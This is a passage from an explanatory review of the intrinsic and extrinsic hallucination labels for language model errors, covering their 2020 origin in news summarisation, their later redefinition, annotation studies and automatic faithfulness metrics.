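# Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination: what the two labels say about language model errors and what they leave out

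## What the two labels compare

In research on language models, a hallucination is content in a model's output that the relevant reference does not support. Researchers differ on whether that reference is a document the user supplied, the model's training text, or the facts of the world. They commonly sort hallucinations into two types, intrinsic and extrinsic, a division that dates from a 2020 study of machine-written news summaries. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the definitions that later papers tend to cite. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, meaning the text the model had to work from. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true.

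Both definitions describe a relation between two texts, so a reader can apply the labels without knowing how the model produced the output. It is harder to tell whether we can learn anything about the causes of errors from the labels, and the answer depends on what sorting the errors involves.

### How a model comes to write unsupported text

A language model generates text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. It starts from a prompt, the text that a user or application provides, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the probabilities match how sentences continue in a very large collection of text.

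A fact in a model's output can come from the prompt, such as an article the user pasted in for summarising, or from the model's weights, if the training text contained it. Researchers call knowledge stored in the weights parametric knowledge. A single sentence can mix the two sources, and its wording does not show which one supplied a given name or date.

The basic procedure also has no step that compares the finished sentence with the article or with the world. If a sentence about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) begins "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in", almost any year completes it grammatically, and the model must assign probabilities to the possible years whether or not its weights encode the right one. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that a model can give high probability to a guess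 merely because it fits learned patterns. A guessed year also reads as smoothly as one the model has learned. Ji and colleagues observe that hallucinated text is hard to catch at first glance because it seems to rest on some real context.

### The sorting rule

A claim is the smallest statement in an output that a reader can check on its own. One text entails another if the second must be true when the first is, and contradicts it if the second must then be false. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction, or neutral, which means neither relation holds. Faithfulness is the output's agreement with the source, and factuality is its agreement with the world. Ji and colleagues separate the two because some earlier work had measured "factual" correctness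 against the source and so did not distinguish them.

With these terms the rule runs as follows:

1. Fix the source and split the output into claims.
2. If the source entails a claim, the claim is faithful.
3. If the source contradicts the claim, it is an intrinsic hallucination.
4. If the source does neither, the claim is an extrinsic hallucination.
5. Separately, check the claim against the world to find out whether it is true.

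A claim *c* is faithful if the source *S* entails it (*S* ⊨ *c*), an intrinsic hallucination if *S* entails its negation (*S* ⊨ ¬*c*), and an extrinsic hallucination if *S* entails neither. These categories don't overlap unless the source contradicts itself. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) removed self-contradictory documents before labelling model-written summaries with similar categories.

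Gumaan defines the labels for whole outputs, treating the input and the output each as a set of assertions. An output is intrinsically hallucinated if at least one of its assertions is logically incompatible with the input, and extrinsically hallucinated if it contains an assertion that the input does not entail. Contradicted assertions also meet the second condition, so his extrinsic formula needs the added requirement, found in Ji and colleagues' definition, that the source does not contradict the claim. A single output can contain claims of both types.

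### An example: the first Ebola vaccine

Suppose the source is the sentence "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019", shortened from an example in Ji and colleagues' survey. The first four rows of the table classify four claims a model might produce from it. The last two rows use an altered source that gives the year as 2021.

| Year in the source | Claim in the output | Relation to the source | Label | True? |
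|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The first Ebola vaccine won FDA approval in 2019. | Source entails it | Faithful | Yes |
| 2019 | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021. | Source contradicts it | Intrinsic | No |
| 2019 | The vaccine's brand name is Ervebo. | Neither | Extrinsic | Yes |
| 2019 | The vaccine requires three doses. | Neither | Extrinsic | No |
| 2021 (wrong) | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | Source contradicts it | Intrinsic | Yes |
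| 2021 (wrong) | The first Ebola vaccine won FDA approval in 2021. | Source entails it | Faithful | No |

The last column needs evidence from outside the source. Merck (2019), the manufacturer, announced the approval of Ervebo on December 20, 2019, and Science News' *In a first, an Ebola vaccine wins approval from the FDA* confirms that the FDA had never approved an Ebola vaccine before. According to the CDC's *Ebola Vaccine Product Information*, patients receive a single dose.

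The brand name and the three doses get the same label, although the brand name would inform a reader and the doses would mislead a clinic. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that true additions can make a text more informative, but report that most of the literature treats them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source.

When the source is altered to give the wrong year, a model that gives the correct year from its parametric knowledge commits an intrinsic hallucination, and a model that copies the mistake is faithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a similar example in which the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model correctly answers 1998. Whether the correct year counts as a failure depends on the task. Someone who wants to know what an article contains needs the article's date, ideally with a warning that it is wrong, while someone asking about vaccine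 history needs the real date.

### Choices hidden in the rule

The definitions leave several decisions open, the first being which text counts as the source. In summarisation, it is the article. In dialogue, Ji and colleagues say it can be the conversation so far, a set of background sentences, or both. This choice can change the label given to the same output. If the prompt for the Ebola example had also included the CDC page, the brand name would be labelled faithful instead of extrinsic, and the three doses would be labelled intrinsic instead of extrinsic.

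Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every test of hallucination fixes three things, often without stating them: a reference that settles what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources of information. In their example, the prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but when a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it departs from the text, while a researcher on general question answering might not. The original distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination cannot be applied when there is no document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that it presupposes a single explicit input. Between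 2023 and 2025, several groups redefined the two labels around other references.

The next decision is how to split an output into claims. Liu and colleagues discuss a summary that reads "TechCorp exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion", written from an article in which the company earned that sum but missed expectations. The sentence is false as a single claim, but if it is split in two, the claim about revenue is true and only the claim about expectations is false. Splitting too finely can remove context that a claim needs. For example, a reader cannot check "The vaccine requires three doses" without knowing which vaccine it concerns. This seems to be a modest problem in practice. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims extracted by a language model and found 13 (3.2%)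 that could not be interpreted without the surrounding text. How finely the output is split matters more. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the way of splitting influences the verdicts of automatic checkers, and that finer splitting does not reliably improve them.

Human annotators also seem to depart from the strict rule when they judge a whole summary at once. Under that rule, one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this on four collections of labelled summaries. They had five language models judge each sentence, then combined each model's judgments by taking either the minimum, which matches the strict rule, or the mean. The human verdicts correlated more closely with the mean for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

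Those correlations are fairly low, and a false alarm by a model affects the minimum more than the mean, so the models' error rates were also checked by hand and found to be small enough for the comparison to hold. In a second manual check, which is easier to interpret, an annotator reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labeled "faithful", and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A summary with one wrong date can therefore be labeled faithful or hallucinated, depending on whether people judge the whole summary or each sentence.

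The line between intrinsic and extrinsic also depends on assuming that the source and the claim concern the same event. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. In the Ebola example, the word "first" makes clear which approval is meant, since only one can be the first. Without that word, the source would only date *an* approval to 2019, there could have been another in 2021, and the same wrong year would count as extrinsic.

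Evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three labels agreed on 98% of the pairs, and all five on 58%. Agreement was weakest for the neutral label, the counterpart of "extrinsic", with a kappa score (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.60, against 0.77 for contradiction. The sentences describe photographs, so it is natural to assume that both sentences in a pair describe the same scene. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, expected more trouble with abstract writing such as government documents, and were surprised to find no major problem. *PropSegmEnt* (2022), which compares whole documents, contains very few contradictions, and tentatively attributes this in part to uncertainty about whether two texts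 refer to the same thing.

Finally, whoever applies the labels has to decide how much background knowledge a reader may use. Strict logical entailment would reject many ordinary paraphrases. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints looser guidelines from early competitions in this field, under which a text t entails a hypothesis h if "a human reading t would infer that h is most likely true". They allow common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive. But a probable inference can be false. A reader of the Ebola sentence might well infer that no other regulator had approved the vaccine earlier, but according to Science News, European regulators had approved it the month before.

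Ding and colleagues tried to mark this boundary. One of their documents says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that Masters champions receive a green jacket would find that claim in the document. They therefore created a separate class for sentences that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. About 9% of the 2,044 sentences they labelled fell into this class and roughly 15% were plainly unfaithful, so counting both as errors would give a rate of about 24%. The name Ervebo would belong to the new class, and the three doses would remain a fabrication. Their scheme assumes that the document is factually correct, so it does not cover the source with the wrong date.

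### Output type and origin

Once someone has made these choices, the label depends only on the claim and the source, not on what produced the claim. If the source gives 2019 and the model writes "approved in 2021", the label is "intrinsic" whatever the cause. The model may have misread the article, a wrong date in its training data may have outweighed the one in the prompt, or the random choice of tokens may have landed on an unlikely year. A developer could even have trained it to misstate dates.

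Claims with the same origin can also get different labels. If a model writes the year 2019, recalled from its weights, the claim is faithful when the source correctly gives that year, intrinsic when the source has been altered to give another year, and extrinsic when the source gives no date. The process inside the model may be the same in all three cases.

The labels give some evidence about the cause of an error. When an output contradicts the prompt, the prompt must have contained relevant information, so a lack of information alone cannot explain the error. An unsupported addition suggests that the model drew on its weights or guessed. *The Map of Misbelief* builds on this intuition, linking intrinsic errors to a failure to use the input and extrinsic ones to gaps in knowledge.

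Ding and colleagues' data contain a clear exception to this intuition. A golf report described a day with five holes-in-one, which tied a record, and credited two of them to Camilo Villegas. A model's summary stated that Villegas tied the record with his two. The annotators classed this as fabricated, the category that corresponds to extrinsic, but every element of the sentence appears in the report, and the most likely explanation is that the model combined them incorrectly. Measuring how often the labels match the origins of errors requires evidence beyond the output and the source, such as whether the model gives the right answer without the document.

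## 2020: the distinction as first drawn for news summaries

The two labels came out of research on automatic summarisation. An extractive system copies whole sentences from an article, while an abstractive system writes new ones and can therefore write false ones. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, believed they were the first to study this problem. They read 100 headline-length summaries by a standard neural network of the time and judged 27 of them "fake". One source sentence was about a plan to return Bosnian Muslims to their homes, which was postponed after the UN refugee agency withdrew from a joint scheme. The network wrote "bosnian moslems postponed" and added that the agency had pulled out of Bosnia.

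ROUGE, the usual automatic score, did not reveal the mistake. It measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. The Bosnian summary scored 0.57 on the single-word version, while the best system in the study averaged 0.37.

Every word of that false summary appears in the source sentence. Cao, Wei and colleagues found that the network tended to treat the words nearest a verb as its subject and object. They extracted short statements of who did what from each source sentence and gave these to a new network along with the sentence, and the number of fake summaries fell from 27 to 6. They had no separate category for errors that add something from outside the article.

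### Sorting errors "by the information source"

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues introduced the two categories in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They called a summary hallucinated if it contains a span of one or more words that the article does not support, but exempted paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article. They divided hallucinations "by the information source". An intrinsic hallucination combines material from the article in a way that misrepresents it, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article.

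The paper's main example is an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system described Khan as a "former London mayor", and another described Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate". Both are intrinsic hallucinations, because they use words from the article to make claims it does not support. A third system changed Goldsmith's first name to "Nigel", which is extrinsic because that name is not in the article. The year 2016, which appears in the journalist's own summary and in another system's output, is correct but also extrinsic, because the article never gives the year of the election.

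These definitions do not require an intrinsic hallucination to contradict the source; later papers added that requirement. The article does not say whether Khan had ever been mayor, so "former London mayor" would be extrinsic under the later rule. The summary's claim that Camilo Villegas tied a golf record would be intrinsic under the 2020 definition, since all of its elements come from the report.

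Maynez and colleagues also described an intrinsic hallucination that is true. In their example, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two, and a journalist writes "President Obama" in the summary. Maynez and colleagues defined a factual hallucination as correct information that is missing from the document, whether intrinsic or extrinsic. They considered such additions acceptable if they improved the summary, but acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on this.

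An annotator can check only whether the parts of a phrase occur in the article, not where the model got them, although the words "by the information source" suggest that the label records the model's source. The system that called Khan a former mayor could have taken "former London mayor" from the many BBC articles in its training data.

### Marking 2,500 summaries

The articles came from XSum, a dataset Narayan, Cohen and Lapata built from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017 (*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, 2018). Each article opens with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author. The researchers removed this sentence and used it as the reference summary for the rest of the article. On average, the remaining text is 431 words long and the summary is 23.

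Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the part of XSum that developers hold back from training. They collected summaries from four systems, all trained on the rest of the dataset:

- PtGen, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article;
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics;
- TranS2S, a Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that started from random weights;
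- BertS2S, a similar Transformer that started from the weights of BERT, a model pretrained on a large body of general text.

They dropped the fifth system, based on GPT-2, because of its low ROUGE scores. The remaining four systems and the journalists' own sentences gave five summaries per article, for a total of 2,500 article-summary pairs.

Three annotators, all fluent in English, judged every pair after completing two pilot rounds. They marked each span that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They were told to ignore the quality of the summary. The published rates count a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators gave the same label to at least one word. The table gives percentages of each writer's 500 summaries. Its last column comes from a second study.

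| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Faithful | Unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 7.8 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | not judged |

The unanimity rule removes the marks of a single overeager annotator, but it also counts a summary as faithful when only one or two annotators saw a problem. This probably changes the results considerably. The second study included 1,869 of the 2,000 model summaries because they contained at least one marked hallucination, but the percentages in the table imply that only about 1,531 did. The paper does not explain the gap. If one annotator's mark was enough for the second study, at least one annotator found a hallucination in about 93% of the model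 summaries, compared with 77% under the unanimity rule.

The appendix reports how well the annotators agreed when sorting words into faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, conventionally considered substantial agreement. Each score covers all three categories, so it doesn't show how well the annotators could tell intrinsic from extrinsic once they agreed that a word was unsupported.

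The boundaries of the spans are less reliable than the rates per summary. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations* shows a record in which an annotator marked a whole sentence about the golfer Rory McIlroy as one extrinsic span. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) report in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that annotators often did this when a summary missed the point of the article, so a marked span can include names that the article does mention.

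Rates per summary also don't measure how much of each summary is unsupported. PtGen and BertS2S had nearly the same share of summaries with extrinsic content, but the annotators marked 12,075 extrinsic words in PtGen's output and 9,302 in BertS2S's.

### How much of the added content was true

In the second study, three annotators checked each of the 1,869 summaries using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. Annotators were to call a summary factual only after finding support for everything in it, and a summary counts as factual in the published figures only if all three called it factual. Agreement was higher than in the first study, with kappas of 0.88 to 0.91. Maynez and colleagues left out the journalists' sentences, which they presumed to be true.

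Only 7.8% of BertS2S's summaries were unfaithful yet factual, and the shares for the other systems were lower. Even with these counted as acceptable, only 34.7% of BertS2S's summaries passed. The paper concludes that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Its appendix gives about 94% for the four systems together and about 90% for BertS2S alone.

These percentages describe whole summaries, although the paper states its conclusion in terms of hallucinations. The GPT-2 system correctly added the year 2016 to its sentence about the London election but also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin. Under the second study's rules, the whole sentence counts as erroneous despite the correct year.

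Counting individual facts gives a very different result. Cao, Dong and Cheung took 800 XSum summaries by BART, another pretrained model, and checked each name, date and number separately. The articles supported 1,921 of the 2,838 items. Another 441 were unsupported but true, 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify, and 55 were intrinsic errors. Slightly more than half of the extrinsic items were true. In one example, the article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

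BART may have encoded more factual knowledge than the systems in the 2020 study, and counting single facts instead of whole summaries must also have raised the share of true additions. Comparing the two studies can't separate these effects, so the finding for whole summaries that extrinsic hallucinations are nearly always wrong should not be applied to single facts.

### Why the journalists did as badly as the models

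The journalists' sentences were unfaithful about as often as the models' (76.9%, against 73.1% to 79.3%), and they contained extrinsic content more often than any system's. This is because the researchers who built XSum took the opening sentence out of each news story and used it as the summary. The opening sentence can give facts that the reporter does not repeat, such as a full name or a date, and the shortened article then has no support for them. The 76.9% therefore measures mismatches between the sentences and the shortened articles, and is only weak evidence of how accurately journalists write.

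Narayan, Cohen and Lapata had reported that 36% of the distinct words in the reference summaries do not occur in the articles, compared with 17% in each half of CNN/DailyMail, another large news dataset. They presented this as an advantage, because a system could not succeed by copying. However, a word can be new because the journalist rephrased something or added a fact, and the count does not distinguish the two.

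People write much more faithful summaries when asked to summarise an article. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge summaries as faithful or not, and XSum's references averaged 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries that freelance writers produced for articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail averaged 0.93. The freelancers had some advantage, since they saw the XSum articles with the opening sentence restored and half of their articles came from CNN/DailyMail, the easier dataset. But the original references average 0.64 across the two datasets, so most of the difference remains.

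The mismatch matters even more for training. A system trained on XSum learns to give high probability to the journalist's sentence given the shortened article, so training rewards it for supplying names and dates that are missing from the article. Maynez and colleagues recognised this and attributed the journalists' extrinsic content to how the dataset was made.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues later found fairly direct evidence that such examples do harm. They tested Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It scored 0.97 for faithfulness on XSum when prompted with only an article and a request for a summary. When they added five XSum articles with their reference summaries to the prompt, the score fell to 0.77. Five examples from CNN/DailyMail, whose references are much more faithful (0.84), barely changed the model's score on that dataset's articles (0.99 to 0.98).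 The model's weights did not change, so the drop must come from the prompt, and the poor reference summaries are the most likely reason. The researchers did not sort the errors into intrinsic and extrinsic.

Their results also undermine the argument by Maynez and colleagues in 2020 that systems that hallucinate on XSum's one-sentence summaries must also hallucinate on datasets with longer summaries, where the task is harder. Pegasus, a model that others had trained on each dataset in turn, scored 0.57 on XSum and 0.97 on CNN/DailyMail. The high hallucination rates reported in 2020 seem to be due in large part to XSum itself, and are a poor guide to summarisation in general or to current models.

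Attempts to fix the problem have partly succeeded. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) tested a method that skips the training examples a model finds hardest to predict, on the theory that many of them contain unsupported facts. BART trained this way on XSum added fewer unsupported names, but many of its summaries still contained some. The difficulty of a whole example turned out to be a weak sign of whether it contains unsupported facts, so the remaining errors could still come from such examples that the method failed to skip.

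A group that included Maynez tried a different approach in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). Their model first lists names, dates and numbers for the summary. The researchers delete any that are not in the article, and the model writes the summary from the shortened list. Human raters found these summaries more faithful than those of earlier methods. The distinction is useful here for choosing a remedy, because the filter would catch "Nigel" but not "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", since Khan's name is in the article.

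### Automatic measures and human judgement

Maynez and colleagues also tested which automatic scores agree with the annotators' judgments. The table gives Spearman correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the score ranks summaries exactly as the annotators did.

| Measure | What it compares | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Summary and article | 0.431 | 0.264 |
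| ROUGE-1 | Single words shared with the reference summary | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning to the reference summary | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-2 | Word pairs shared with the reference summary | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest word sequence shared with the reference summary | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Question answering | Answers from the summary and from the article | 0.044 | 0.027 |

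The researchers computed the entailment score with a classifier they had trained on the sentence pairs of Williams, Nangia and Bowman. It did best even though its training data contained no full articles. When they used it to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. The researchers warned that a system could get a high entailment score just by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

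The dataset also partly explains ROUGE's poor result. A summary gains points for repeating the journalist's words, even when those words state facts that the shortened article does not support. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues ranked whole systems instead of single summaries and found that ROUGE-L correlated negatively with faithfulness on XSum (−0.27) and positively on CNN/DailyMail (0.54). When they replaced XSum's references with the freelancers' summaries, the correlation became much more positive. Some later tests, such as the one in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), replace the original references with summaries written by a language model.

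### The guess about causes

Maynez and colleagues suggested a possible cause for each type of error. In most summarisation systems of the time, an encoder turned the article into an internal representation, and a decoder used that representation to write the summary word by word. The researchers suspected that intrinsic hallucinations arise when the system represents the article poorly and so cannot draw the inferences that a summary needs. They expected extrinsic hallucinations to arise when the decoder gets too little information from the article and has learned from mismatched pairs of articles and summaries. Such a decoder works more like an open-ended language model, which continues a text plausibly without having to stick to a source.

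The study did not test this guess. The researchers did not measure how well any system represented its articles, or alter an encoder, a decoder or the training data to see which type of error changed. They compared finished systems that differ in several respects at once. The closest to a controlled comparison is between TranS2S and BertS2S, which differ mainly in their starting weights. BertS2S, the pretrained one, had somewhat lower rates of both intrinsic errors (16.9% against 19.1%) and extrinsic errors (64.1% against 68.1%). But BERT's weights went into both its encoder and its decoder, so the comparison cannot separate the two proposed causes. For intrinsic errors, the paper lists significant differences only between the journalists and each system, not between any two systems.

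The journalists' summaries had the highest rate of extrinsic hallucination in the study because the journalists knew things that the shortened text did not contain. A high extrinsic rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the writer failed to understand the article.

A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung found signs that some of a model's additions are also knowledge, while others are guesses. For each name, date or number *e* in a summary, they estimated two probabilities. The prior, *P*(*e* | *c*), uses only the rest of the summary, *c*. The posterior, *P*(*e* | *c*, *S*), also uses the article, *S*. False additions tended to have low values on both, as expected of guesses, while many true additions had a high posterior, much like items that the article supports. A simple classifier used these two probabilities and whether the item appears in the article to predict whether the item was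 true, and it was correct 91% of the time. Checking only whether the item appears in the article was correct 81% of the time.

The posterior came from a separate model trained on XSum, so it is indirect evidence about what happened inside BART. The researchers also trained a copy of that model on CNN/DailyMail, and it gave many of the true additions a very low probability. For the items where the two models differed most, the researchers searched each dataset for the ten most similar articles. Those items appeared 2.19 times on average in the XSum articles and 0.77 times in the CNN/DailyMail ones, which suggests that BART had learned many of its true additions from XSum's training examples.

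## 2021 to 2022: the labels spread to other tasks and change meaning

Within two years, researchers were applying the two labels to chatbots, question answering, translation and descriptions of data tables as well as to summaries. The labels also changed meaning. In 2020, the difference between them had been whether the material came from the article. Ji and colleagues presented their categories as those of Maynez and colleagues and other earlier work, but they sorted unsupported claims by whether the source contradicts them.

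### One pair of labels for many kinds of source

A definition based on "the source" fits any task in which a model writes from an input. The table gives slightly shortened examples from the survey by Ji and colleagues.

| Task | What serves as the source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing data | A table in which Houston's basketball team has 18 wins and 5 losses | Houston's record is 18–4. | Houston has won six of its last seven games. |
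| Dialogue (hotel search) | A record with the name "Pickwick Hotel" and the price range "moderate" | The hotel is in a high price range. | The hotel is in San Diego. |
| Question answering | Wikipedia pages | The Dow Jones is an index of 30 stock indexes. (The page says 30 companies.) | A Sadducee is a person who acts deceitfully. |
| Translation | A Chinese sentence meaning "Mike goes to the bookstore on Thursday" | Jerry doesn't go to the bookstore. | Mike happily goes there with his friend. |

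Describing data is the simplest case. The table includes the number of losses, which shows that "18–4" is wrong, but has nothing about the last seven games.

In dialogue, the source can include the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own replies. Ji and colleagues therefore treat it as an intrinsic problem when a chatbot contradicts itself, for example by giving different names in reply to "What is your name?" and "May I ask your name?" Read literally, the definition would also count a chatbot's correction of an earlier mistake as an intrinsic hallucination. The survey also reports that researchers tolerate very little hallucination in summaries and data descriptions but more in open-ended chat, where a system should keep the user interested. An extrinsic hallucination can therefore be a fault in a summary but acceptable in chat.

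The definition of hallucination was least settled in question answering. Ji and colleagues found no standard one, and they report that most of the work took world knowledge as the source, although their own two examples use Wikipedia pages. The choice of source can change the label. The table's definition of the Sadducees is false, since they were a Jewish group of the Second Temple period, but it counts as extrinsic only because the retrieved pages neither support nor contradict it. If the source were everything known about the world, the definition would contradict it and become intrinsic, and only claims that nobody can confirm or refute would remain extrinsic.

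The survey also applies the labels to image captions, using a photograph of a chest of drawers as the source. A caption that puts a mirror on top of the chest is intrinsic, because the photograph shows that there isn't one. A caption that mentions letters inside the closed drawers is extrinsic. If the source were a sentence about the chest that didn't mention a mirror, the mirror would also be extrinsic, because the sentence wouldn't rule one out. Whether a caption contradicts the source by adding an item missing from it therefore depends on how complete the source is.

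The translation example does not really fit the definition, because Jerry can stay at home while Mike goes to the bookstore. The sentences conflict only because a translation should be about the same person as the original, so a reader takes "Jerry" as a wrong translation of "Mike". In their section on translation, Ji and colleagues use a looser definition from earlier work, under which an intrinsic hallucination contains information that is incorrect compared with the source.

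One of their dialogue examples is even closer to the 2020 rule. The background text lists four tennis players, including Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, and the chatbot says it likes "Roger Nadal" the most. Nothing in the text contradicts the existence of such a player. Ji and colleagues call the reply intrinsic because the system confused the two names, a reason based on where the material came from.

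### How the new rule relabels old examples

An annotator applying the 2020 rule checks whether the material in a claim occurs in the source, while one applying the 2022 rule checks what the source implies about the claim. The results are often the same, but they can differ in either direction, as the table shows. The first three rows concern the article about the London mayoral nomination. The last two use a passage stating that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014.

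| Claim | Material in the source? | 2020 label | Relation to the source | 2022 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadiq Khan is a former London mayor. | Yes | Intrinsic | Neither | Extrinsic |
| Mr Goldsmith's first name is Nigel. | No | Extrinsic | Source contradicts it | Intrinsic |
| The election is in 2016. | No | Extrinsic | Neither | Extrinsic |
| The FDA approved the vaccine in 2014. | Yes | Intrinsic | Source contradicts it | Intrinsic |
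| The FDA approved the vaccine in 2021. | No | Extrinsic | Source contradicts it | Intrinsic |

Maynez and colleagues assigned the first three of the 2020 labels themselves, and the other two follow from their rule. Under the later rule, "former London mayor" changes from intrinsic to extrinsic because the article doesn't confirm or contradict it. "Nigel" changes from extrinsic to intrinsic because the article gives Goldsmith's first name as Zac.

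The rates published in 2020 are therefore not comparable with later rates obtained under the new rule. Relabelling the same summaries under that rule could raise or lower the share with intrinsic errors.

The 2022 labels merge the two Ebola claims, which the 2020 labels keep apart. Both claims give a wrong year, but 2014 is in the passage as the date of the outbreak, which suggests that the model attached a date to the wrong event. The year 2021 is not in the passage, so the model must have got it some other way. The newer rule is more useful for checking an output, though, because a reader with the article can refute an intrinsic claim but can only observe that an extrinsic one is missing.

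Both rules stayed in use, so a paper that cites the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction may mean either one. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, described intrinsic errors as the result of misinterpreting the source article, which makes the cause of the error part of the definition. Ji and colleagues themselves report that Dziri and colleagues, who worked on chatbots that draw on a database of facts, used "intrinsic" for replies that misuse the subject or object of a stored fact and "extrinsic" for replies that match no valid fact in the database.

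### What annotators counted

Three annotation projects from 2021 looked more closely at errors in news summaries, using XSum and CNN/DailyMail, the two datasets from the previous section.

The largest was by Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. They objected that earlier work had treated factuality as a yes-or-no matter, and sorted errors by the part of the sentence or text that goes wrong. Their examples use the Ebola passage, which Ji and colleagues later borrowed:

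- the wrong relation ("The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019");
- the wrong entity (the FDA approved the *COVID-19* vaccine in 2019);
- the wrong circumstance, such as a time or place (approval in 2014);
- a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing;
- a wrong link between statements, such as events in the wrong order;
- information from outside the article (China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine);
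- grammar so poor that the sentence has no clear meaning.

Pagnoni and colleagues equate the outside-information category with extrinsic hallucination. The first five categories roughly divide up what others call intrinsic hallucination, but a wrong name that is absent from the article, such as "Nigel", could count as a wrong entity or as outside information.

They took 250 articles from each dataset and collected 2,250 summaries of them, from five systems for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum. Three crowd workers judged each of the 4,942 sentences. The workers had to score above 85% on a qualification test, and the researchers kept testing them with planted errors during the work. For each sentence, the workers first decided whether it was factual, meaning supported by the article, and then chose one or more categories of error.

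By the majority verdict, 92% of the XSum summaries contained at least one error, compared with 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries. The most common errors on XSum were outside information and wrong entities. On CNN/DailyMail they were wrong entities and faulty pronouns or other references. About 1% of errors fitted none of the seven categories.

Goyal and Durrett found a similar contrast using the intrinsic and extrinsic labels directly. They divided errors into those about entities, events and other noun phrases, and split each group into intrinsic and extrinsic. They did not split a fourth group, for ungrammatical or badly garbled text. One example article mentions Apple's lawyer Paul Anastassiou and the phone company Telstra. "Paul Telstra" is an intrinsic entity error, and a claim that Apple held a press conference, which the article does not mention, is an extrinsic event error.

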